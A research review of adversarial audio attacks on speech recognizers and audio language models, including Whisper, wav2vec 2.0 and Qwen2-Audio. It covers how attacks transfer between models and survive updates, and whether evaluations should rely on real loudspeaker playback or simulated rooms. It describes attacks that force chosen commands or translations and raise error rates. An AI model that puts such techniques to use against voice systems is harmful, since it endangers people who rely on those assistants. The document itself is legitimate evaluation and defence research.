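Two of the commands worked on a new recognizer through a real loudspeaker, so an exact phrase can transfer through the air, though the team doesn't give the number of trials. If the team again counted correct words, as in its file tests, the 66% for "airplane mode on" could mean that the recognizer got two of the three words right. In that case, the whole phrase may never have transferred, and its 0% through the loudspeaker may not have an acoustic cause.

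None of the several songs the team tried on DeepSpeech worked. The team then altered ten songs further with Carlini and Wagner's method until DeepSpeech returned the command, and Kaldi still recognized it too. One file can therefore work on two very different recognizers if the search uses both. The team tested these songs only as files, not over a loudspeaker.

The 2022 follow-up concludes that attacks of this type are unlikely to make real-world recognizers transcribe a chosen sentence. This conclusion is too strong, given the iFLYTEK results and the original Devil's Whisper results on voice assistants. But both of those teams had prepared their files for noise or for the particular target, and the files in the DeepSpeech experiments were not prepared for either.

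### Newer architectures

DeepSpeech uses a recurrent network, and removing that component from the small recognizer raised transfer from 42% to 88%. Many later recognizers use transformers instead, so the earlier results of zero transfer may not apply to them. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports that targeted examples transfer between self-supervised recognizers, which first learn from speech without transcripts. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are two widely used recognizers of this kind.

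*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) measured untargeted transfer within and beyond this family. The attack listens to the start of a sentence, uses a language model to predict the next words, and adds three seconds of disturbance at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. It was tested on files, with twelve combinations of listening time and delay.

| Made on | Tested on | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, attacked |
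|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | about 2% | 11.3–35.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | about 2% | 11.3% on average |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | about 2% | 8.4% on average |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | about 4% | 4.4% on average |

The attack barely affected Whisper, and three variants did no better, including one made on HuBERT and one given the upcoming words. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use context to override damaged sounds, that its input features differ from those of the other two recognizers, and that it has clean speech on both sides of the three-second disturbance. They conclude that the architecture is the main reason.

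Their experiment can't quite establish that, because none of the four attacks used Whisper or anything similar during the search. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, did use it. They attacked four representations of speech at once, among them those of HuBERT and Whisper, and tried to make all four differ as much as possible from their values for clean speech. The resulting files caused errors on seven recognizers that had played no part in the search:

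| Recognizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |

These are word error rates for English recordings of one speaker. The random noise was slightly louder than the attack, so loudness alone can't explain the errors. The published average of 61.3% includes HuBERT and Whisper, which were used in the search. The average for the seven recognizers not used in the search is 40.6%.

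The attack also affected language models that accept audio. On the same recordings, it raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 3.0% to 97.3%, and on Chinese speech Gemini 3 Flash's rate reached 81.3%. The disturbance covered the whole recording and was louder than the one Xie and colleagues used, so comparing the two papers doesn't show how much including Whisper in the search helped. The two papers do show that an attack can work on recognizers of several designs without access to any of them.

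Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier attack methods on the same recognizers, which is about as close as recent work comes to re-testing old attacks on new models. They made new files with those methods, so the results don't show how long an existing file keeps working. One method, AudioShield, caused an average word error rate of 14% on the seven unseen recognizers with the single-speaker recordings and 53% with English recordings of many speakers, so a transfer rate depends heavily on the recordings as well as on the pair of recognizers. AudioShield's disturbance was louder than the speech in both cases.

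### A fine-tuned copy

Organizations often fine-tune a public recognizer, training it further on their own data. *TransferBreaker* tests untargeted examples made on four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, against copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The disturbances are faint, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels.

Across the twelve combinations of model and language, the examples caused an average word error rate of 136% on the public models and 93% on the fine-tuned copies. The copies' error rate on clean speech was 16%. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the problem.

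This looks like the opposite of the DeepSpeech result, but the studies differed in two ways. A fine-tuned copy starts from the public model's weights, whereas each copy of DeepSpeech was trained from scratch. The *TransferBreaker* examples also only had to cause errors. Neither study tested the other's combination of training method and attack goal, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

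An attack with an easy goal can still fail to transfer between versions of the same model. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make the output of noise-suppression models unintelligible, using disturbances hidden from human listeners, and found no transfer between three versions of one model. When they made the disturbance using two versions and tested it on the third, the speech sounded worse, but people could still have understood it.

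A company can also train a new version to resist examples made on the old one. *TransferBreaker* proposes a defence that does this, and it cut the average word error rate under attack from 93% to 28%. When an attacker copied the defence to build a substitute model, the rate was between 37% and 49% in the six combinations tested.

### Three months of updates to commercial services

Cheng and colleagues made 50 to 100 ALIF files for each of four cloud services. All the files worked on 1 October 2022, and the team uploaded them again three months later.

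| Service | Files still working in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% |
| Tencent | 94.1% |
| Azure | 91.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 74.0% |

The test used files throughout. It gives no information about how many of them would have worked through a loudspeaker on either date.

Given the stated range of 50 to 100 files, the percentages imply that 54 of 59 still worked on Azure and 57 of 77 on iFLYTEK. The 95% interval for iFLYTEK is 63% to 83%, and would be wider if files for the same command tend to fail together. The team repeated the uploads on three more dates in January and got identical rates each time. Chance variation between uploads is therefore unlikely to explain the losses, so Tencent, Azure and iFLYTEK had probably changed something since October.

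Cheng and colleagues take the result as evidence that ALIF withstands updates better than attacks that add a disturbance to other audio. They argue that fine-tuning moves a recognizer's decision boundaries, which disables most older examples, and they cite Devil's Whisper, whose files stopped working on later versions. But they tested no rival attack over the same three months, and Amazon's 100% could mean that Amazon had not changed its model. The *TransferBreaker* results also suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of an attack's effect intact when the attack only has to cause recognition errors.

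ALIF's files are distorted speech that contains the command, so an update that makes a recognizer better at understanding poor speech should help them. A command hidden in a song would not have this advantage, because a better recognizer might well return the lyrics or nothing.

Switching to another product from the same company can affect an attack's success more than three months of updates. Cheng and colleagues took attack files that worked on Microsoft's and iFLYTEK's speech services and tried them on the same companies' subtitling tools. Five of ten worked on Microsoft's tool and five of eleven on iFLYTEK's.

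### Whisper and audio language models

Attackers who have Whisper's weights and can submit audio files to it can make it return an exact sentence of their choice. Olivier and Raj tried to make every size of the original 2022 release return "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They succeeded with 76% to 100% of recordings on the English-only models and 53% to 82% on the multilingual ones. Each figure is based on only 17 recordings, so the differences between sizes are uncertain. The first word was especially hard to change, and the attack worked properly only after they gave that word extra weight in the search.

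The loudness figures for the larger models don't quite fit the paper's rule. Olivier and Raj counted an example only if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 decibels, but they list an average of 26.6 decibels for successful examples on the largest model. Either some of those examples had louder perturbations than the rule allows, or the average includes other examples.

Attacks can also target Whisper's functions beyond transcription. Whisper detects the language before transcribing, and Olivier and Raj made a single disturbance that pushed this detection towards Serbian. The disturbance raised word error rates by 20 to 40 points on recordings it had not been made for. Raina (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, made a short sound that causes Whisper to translate speech when the user has asked for a transcript. The sound can be added to the start of any recording, so the attacker doesn't need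 to know what the person will say.

Olivier and Raj state that they altered files and did not test real acoustic conditions. Playback evidence for exact phrases comes mostly from older recognizers:

| Recognizer | Exact phrase or chosen behaviour, as a file | Same goal, through a loudspeaker | Errors only, through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | yes | yes, in several experiments | not the usual goal |
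| Kaldi | yes | yes, with rates that vary widely by room and equipment | not the usual goal |
| wav2vec 2.0 | yes | 4 of 10 plays of one file | not tested in that experiment |
| Whisper | yes | not tested by Olivier and Raj | yes, on Whisper-small |
| Qwen2-Audio | yes | yes, in one study | yes, in the same study |

The Whisper-small result comes from Liao and colleagues. Their files also transferred to smaller and larger versions of Whisper and to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, but they tested that transfer without playback. An attacker who needs the recognizer to output a particular sentence has a harder task, and the DeepSpeech and Kaldi results can't show how much harder it is on Whisper.

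Olivier and Raj published all their adversarial examples and their code, so anyone could test the examples on later versions of Whisper, first as files and then through a loudspeaker.

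## Should the standard test be physical playback or large-scale simulation?

The best standard is probably to simulate thousands of examples in hundreds of rooms, then play a random sample of the same examples in real rooms to find out how far to trust the simulated success rate. Physical playback can't cover that many examples and rooms, but it is the only way to show that an attack works on real equipment.

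### The argument for playback

Schönherr and colleagues argue that adversarial examples for speech recognizers are "a real threat" only if the recognizer still returns the attacker's target after the sound has travelled through the air. They add that estimating a room's exact impulse response is nearly impossible without access to the room.

Counting only attacks that work over a loudspeaker is too narrow as a general definition of a threat. An attacker can upload an altered recording to a transcription service, or post a video that a platform transcribes automatically, without using a loudspeaker. The argument for requiring physical playback is much stronger for smart speakers and voice-controlled door locks, where playing sound in the room is usually the only way to attack them.

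A better reason to insist on playback is that more simulated trials can't correct a mistake in the simulator. If the software leaves out the loudspeaker, even a million trials will only give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Ettenhofer and colleagues found an 86% success rate in simulated rooms but zero in an office, and simulating more rooms would have made the 86% more precise without narrowing that gap.

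The problem is worse when the same simulator generates both the rooms used to make the attack and those used to test it, because the test can't reveal whether the attack works only under that simulator's assumptions.

### The argument for simulation

Playback is slow, at about 13 seconds per play in Yakura and Sakuma's experiment. *AS2T* argues that physical evaluation is difficult on a large scale, and uses simulation instead.

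*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) covers attacks on language models that listen and speak at the same time. It simulates playback in 120 rooms, with reverberation times from 0.2 to 0.9 seconds and voices babbling in the background. One attack uses 1,000 recordings, and the evaluation covers five levels of disturbance. Playing every recording at every level in 120 real rooms would take 600,000 plays, or 90 days without a break at Yakura and Sakuma's pace.

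Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In a real room, moving the loudspeaker changes its distance, angle and echoes all at once. Another laboratory can also rerun a simulation exactly, without access to the original room.

Playback has a statistical weakness too, because most teams use only a few rooms. Suppose a team wants to estimate an attack's average success rate over all the rooms where someone might use it. The expected squared error of the estimate is

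$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $b$ is the systematic error of the test, $v$ is the variance of the success rate between rooms, and $n$ is the number of rooms. A simulator can make $n$ enormous, but $b$ stays the same. Playback in randomly chosen rooms has a $b$ near zero, but $n$ may be one.

If the standard deviation between rooms is 15 percentage points, a test in one real room will typically miss the average by about 15 points, and a test in four rooms by about 7.5. A simulator that always gives a rate 10 points too high would be more accurate than the one-room test but less accurate than the four-room test. The choice therefore depends largely on the simulator's bias, $b$, which researchers can measure only by playing some of the examples over real loudspeakers.

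Tests in real rooms can also be systematically biased, because researchers rarely choose the rooms at random. They use their own offices and meeting rooms, which may have little in common with a kitchen or a car.

### Eight million evaluations in *Room for Error*

*Room for Error*, by Cullen and colleagues, argues that researchers have left out important acoustic factors because physical tests are hard to scale up. These factors include how a room's layout affects the sound and whether people nearby would notice the attack. The paper combines real-world tests with a fast simulation framework and reports more than 8 million evaluations. Physically playing that many samples, at 13 seconds each, would take more than three years.

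Their main result is that "acoustic awareness" increased word error rates on Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5%. This is a relative increase, not a success rate, so it would raise a word error rate of 20% to 38.9%, or one of 2% to 3.9%. It is also the largest increase rather than a typical one.

Most of the comparisons between simulation and playback suggest that tests without realistic acoustics make attacks look too successful. But if attackers can improve an attack by accounting for acoustics, a test that uses only attacks that ignore acoustics may underestimate the risk.

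The abstract gives no figure for how closely the simulator agreed with the real-world tests. A large number of evaluations doesn't make up for this, because it reduces only the $v/n$ part of the error. To apply the simulated results to real rooms, a reader needs to know how often the same examples had the same outcome in the simulator and in the real-world tests.

#### Two signal-to-noise ratios

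Cullen and colleagues propose a two-part ratio, with one part for concealment at the source and one for the effect at the victim's device. This ratio matters most when the speech and the disturbance come from different places.

Suppose a person is talking 1 metre from a phone, and a bystander stands 4 metres from the talker. The speech has a level of 65 decibels at 1 metre, and a hidden loudspeaker plays a disturbance at 55 decibels at 1 metre. A ratio calculated from those two levels is 10 decibels wherever the loudspeaker is. Ignoring echoes and other noise, each sound loses 6 decibels every time the distance doubles, so the position of the loudspeaker changes what the bystander and the phone receive:

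| Position of the attacker's loudspeaker | Ratio for the bystander | Ratio at the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre from the bystander, 4 metres from the phone | −2 dB | 22 dB |
| 4 metres from the bystander, 25 centimetres from the phone | 10 dB | −2 dB |

In the first position, the bystander hears a disturbance slightly louder than the speech, while the phone receives very little of it. In the second, the disturbance is stronger at the phone and harder for the bystander to notice. A paper that reported only "10 decibels" would describe both attacks the same way.

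The distinction matters less when one loudspeaker plays both the speech and the disturbance. They take the same path, so distance alone doesn't change the ratio of their levels, although the room may weaken some frequencies more than others.

### Replay detection after the simulator

Researchers working on replay detection have already tried relying on simulation. In a replay attack, someone records a person's voice and plays the recording to a voice login. A replay detector tries to tell such recordings from live speech. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions that compare detectors.

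The 2017 competition used real replays. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organizers wanted a much more controlled set-up for the next one, so that they could study the threat more thoroughly. They simulated 27 acoustic environments and nine types of attack, which gave 243 conditions.

The organizers also hid real recordings from three rooms in the test, with 540 genuine utterances and 2,160 replays, but didn't count them towards the ranking. A later paper, also called *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), reported the results. The table gives equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts replays, which would be 50% for guessing.

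| Detector | Simulated replays | Real replays |
|---|---|---|
| Team T28 | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Team T10 | 1.08% | 37.04% |
| Team T45 | 1.23% | 25.03% |
| Team T44 | 1.29% | 41.11% |
| Team T53 | 1.66% | 32.64% |
| Organizers' baseline B01 | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Organizers' baseline B02 | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The simulated test gave the wrong ranking as well as the wrong error rates. B01 was sixth of these seven detectors on simulated replays and first on real ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.07, so for this group the simulated ranking did not help predict the real one. Team T28 also entered a combination of three detectors, which did better than its single detector in simulation (0.39% error) but much worse on real replays (30.74%).

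The organizers suggest that the detectors overfitted the simulated data or couldn't cope with background noise, which the simulation left out. They think noise is the likelier explanation because the two sets of results agreed better in the quieter rooms. If they are right, the failure is partly due to this simulator rather than to simulation in general.

In 2021 the organizers went back to testing in real rooms, but entrants still had to train their detectors on the simulated replays from 2019. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with nine rooms, three types of microphone and six distances between talker and microphone. Every entry fell well short of perfect detection. The best system had an equal error rate of 24.25%, according to *asvspoof 2021 pa*, a dataset summary from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

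The detectors' results changed only modestly between the competition's preliminary and final tests, even though the final test added new rooms and a new playback device. Moving from simulated to real recordings therefore seems to have hurt their results much more than moving between these real conditions. Liu and colleagues still call simulation an attractive alternative because it supplies plentiful data at little cost.

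The 2021 test was not completely realistic either, because the "genuine" talker was a high-quality loudspeaker playing speech from an existing collection. The detectors had to distinguish a loudspeaker playing an original recording from one playing a copy, which may be harder than recognizing a live person. Physical tests can also include simulated parts, and a paper should identify them.

#### A more detailed simulator

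Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, built a simulator that included details simple room models leave out: measurements of how talkers and loudspeakers send sound in different directions, a choice of 28 surface materials, and background noise 5 to 40 decibels quieter than the speech. They also simulated four real microphone arrays. They trained detectors only on the simulated recordings, then tested them on real recordings made with the same arrays.

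One version of their detector, which compares the timing of sound waves at neighbouring microphones, had these average equal error rates over the four arrays:

| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 9.7% |
| Real, indoor lounge | 33.3% |
| Real, outdoors | 46.1% |
| Real, moving vehicle | 49.1% |
| Real, quiet study room | 59.0% |

The detector did worst in the quiet room, which one might expect to be the easiest. At 59%, it did worse than guessing, so it had learned something misleading about that room from the simulation. Neri and Virtanen think the most likely cause is the talker's position. In their simulator, the sound always arrived from within 10 degrees of straight ahead, but the talkers in the quiet room were in widely varying positions. The background noise also differed, and they can't separate the effects of the two using their data.

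They also compared maps of the directions from which sound reached one of the arrays, using simulated recordings and real ones from the lounge. The maps looked broadly alike, yet this detector's error rate on that array rose from 8.9% in simulation to 19.2% in the lounge. A simulator can therefore seem realistic on one acoustic measure and still give the wrong error rate. Researchers checking a simulator of audio attacks need to compare attack outcomes as well as room responses.

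The size of the loss in replay detection can't predict the loss for an attack, because a replay detector depends on faint traces of a second recording, while an attacker can choose a sound that survives playback. But both problems involve software that fits itself to simulated sound, and that fit can depend on details that real rooms lack. Simulation can still rank attacks correctly, as it did for three ways of preparing an attack in the experiments by Ettenhofer and colleagues.

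### Simulate widely, then play a random sample

A combined test would use simulation for coverage and playback to measure the simulator's error. The *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) evaluation plan had a simple version of this, with mostly real replays and a smaller share of simulated ones, so that the organizers could score each detector on both. For attacks, a stronger design would test the same examples under both conditions:

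1. Before playing anything, the researchers fix the success rule, the number of plays and the rooms.
2. They test every example in many simulated rooms, preferably with a different simulator from the one they used to make the examples.
3. They draw a random sample for playback, both from the examples that worked in simulation and from those that failed.
4. They play every sampled example equally often in several real rooms that they didn't use to make the attack or adjust the simulator.
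5. They play the unaltered recordings in the same positions and at the same level.

In a hypothetical study, 6,000 of 10,000 examples work in simulation. The researchers draw 100 that worked and 100 that failed, and play each one ten times in each of four rooms. They count an example as working in a room if at least five of the ten plays succeed.

| Real room | Worked in simulation: how many of 100 also worked here | Failed in simulation: how many of 100 worked here |
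|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 48 | 9 |
| Office | 36 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 24 | 3 |
| Meeting room | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 30 | 5 |

The share that carries over is 30%. To estimate the physical success rate for all 10,000 examples, the researchers weight the two groups by their true sizes:

$$0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 20\% .$$

The simulated success rate was 60%, three times the physical rate. Averaging the two columns would give a physical rate of 17.5%, which is too low because the failed examples make up half of the sample but only 40% of the full set.

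Testers can find out whether a simulator has predictive value only by playing the examples that failed in simulation as well as those that worked. In this study, an example that worked in simulation was six times as likely to work in a real room as one that failed. The simulator is therefore useful for choosing examples, even though it greatly overestimates the success rate. If 20% of each group had worked, the overall physical rate would still have been 20%, but the simulated results would not have helped predict which examples would work.

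The number of rooms limits the precision more than the number of examples does. Carry-over rates in the four rooms ranged from 12% to 48%. If the rooms were a random selection, the 95% interval for the average over all such rooms would be about 5% to 55%. Testing 50 examples from each group in eight rooms would take the same number of plays and, with similar variation between rooms, would narrow the margin from about ±25 percentage points to about ±13.

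The physical test takes 8,000 plays, or about 29 hours at 13 seconds each, plus time for the controls and for setting up each room. That is a lot of work for a small team, but much less than playing all 10,000 examples.

The 30% carry-over applies only to this attack, recognizer and simulator, so a new kind of attack needs its own playback sample. Multiplying later simulated results by the same figure could be wrong, because the change from simulated to real recordings can differ greatly between systems. In the ASVspoof results, Baseline B01's error rate barely changed on real recordings, while Team T28's rose almost fortyfold.

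### What a report should include

Even a well-designed test is hard to interpret if the paper leaves out the conditions. These seven items would prevent most of the misreadings that playback results invite:

| Item | What to publish | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-speech control | Results for the unaltered recording, and for a plain spoken command when the attack has a target, at the same position and level | Crediting an attack with errors that playback causes, or calling a device resistant when it can't hear anyone |
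| Sound level at the microphone | Separate levels for the speech, the disturbance and the room's noise, plus the ratio where a bystander would stand | Treating a loud attack at close range as equivalent to a quiet one across the room |
| Rooms and hardware | Room size, reverberation time, positions, and the models of loudspeaker and microphone | Taking a result from one desk as a result for homes or offices in general |
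| Per-play results | One row for every play, with the transcript or action | Confusing a few reliable files with many unreliable ones |
| Exclusions | The number of examples, commands, recognizers and rooms dropped, with the stage and the reason | Reading a success rate among selected cases as the rate among all attempts |
| Recognizer version and date | Model name, version, settings and test date, with the device's software version | Blaming the room for a change in the recognizer, or presenting an old weakness as current |
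| Released recordings | The original files and what the microphone picked up | Having to guess whether a later failure came from the sound or the recognizer |

*GhostPrefix* (2026) reports several of these details. Its attack plays a reusable sound that doesn't need exact timing relative to the victim's speech. Background noise measured at the receiving laptop averaged 42.0 decibels in an office, 59.8 in an apartment and 66.5 in a car. The researchers name the laptop, phones and portable loudspeaker, and played each pairing of attack sound and speech ten times with uncontrolled delays.

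A reader can therefore see that the apartment was much noisier than the office and that the ten plays varied in timing. But the indoor tests used only two speech recordings as the victim's voice, so repeating them shows little about how well the attack would work with other speakers or sentences. The noise measurements also don't include the attack's level at the laptop, which a reader would need to compare the result with another paper's attack.

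Releasing recordings of physical tests would do the most to ease the conflict between scale and realism. Once a team has played and recorded its examples in eight rooms, anyone can run the recordings through hundreds of recognizers, including future ones, without setting up a loudspeaker. The recordings can test the recognizer but not the rest of a product, because an ordinary recording can't reproduce what another device's microphone array would have picked up. Recordings of attacks that still work could also help attackers, so researchers may need to give the manufacturer time to respond before publishing.
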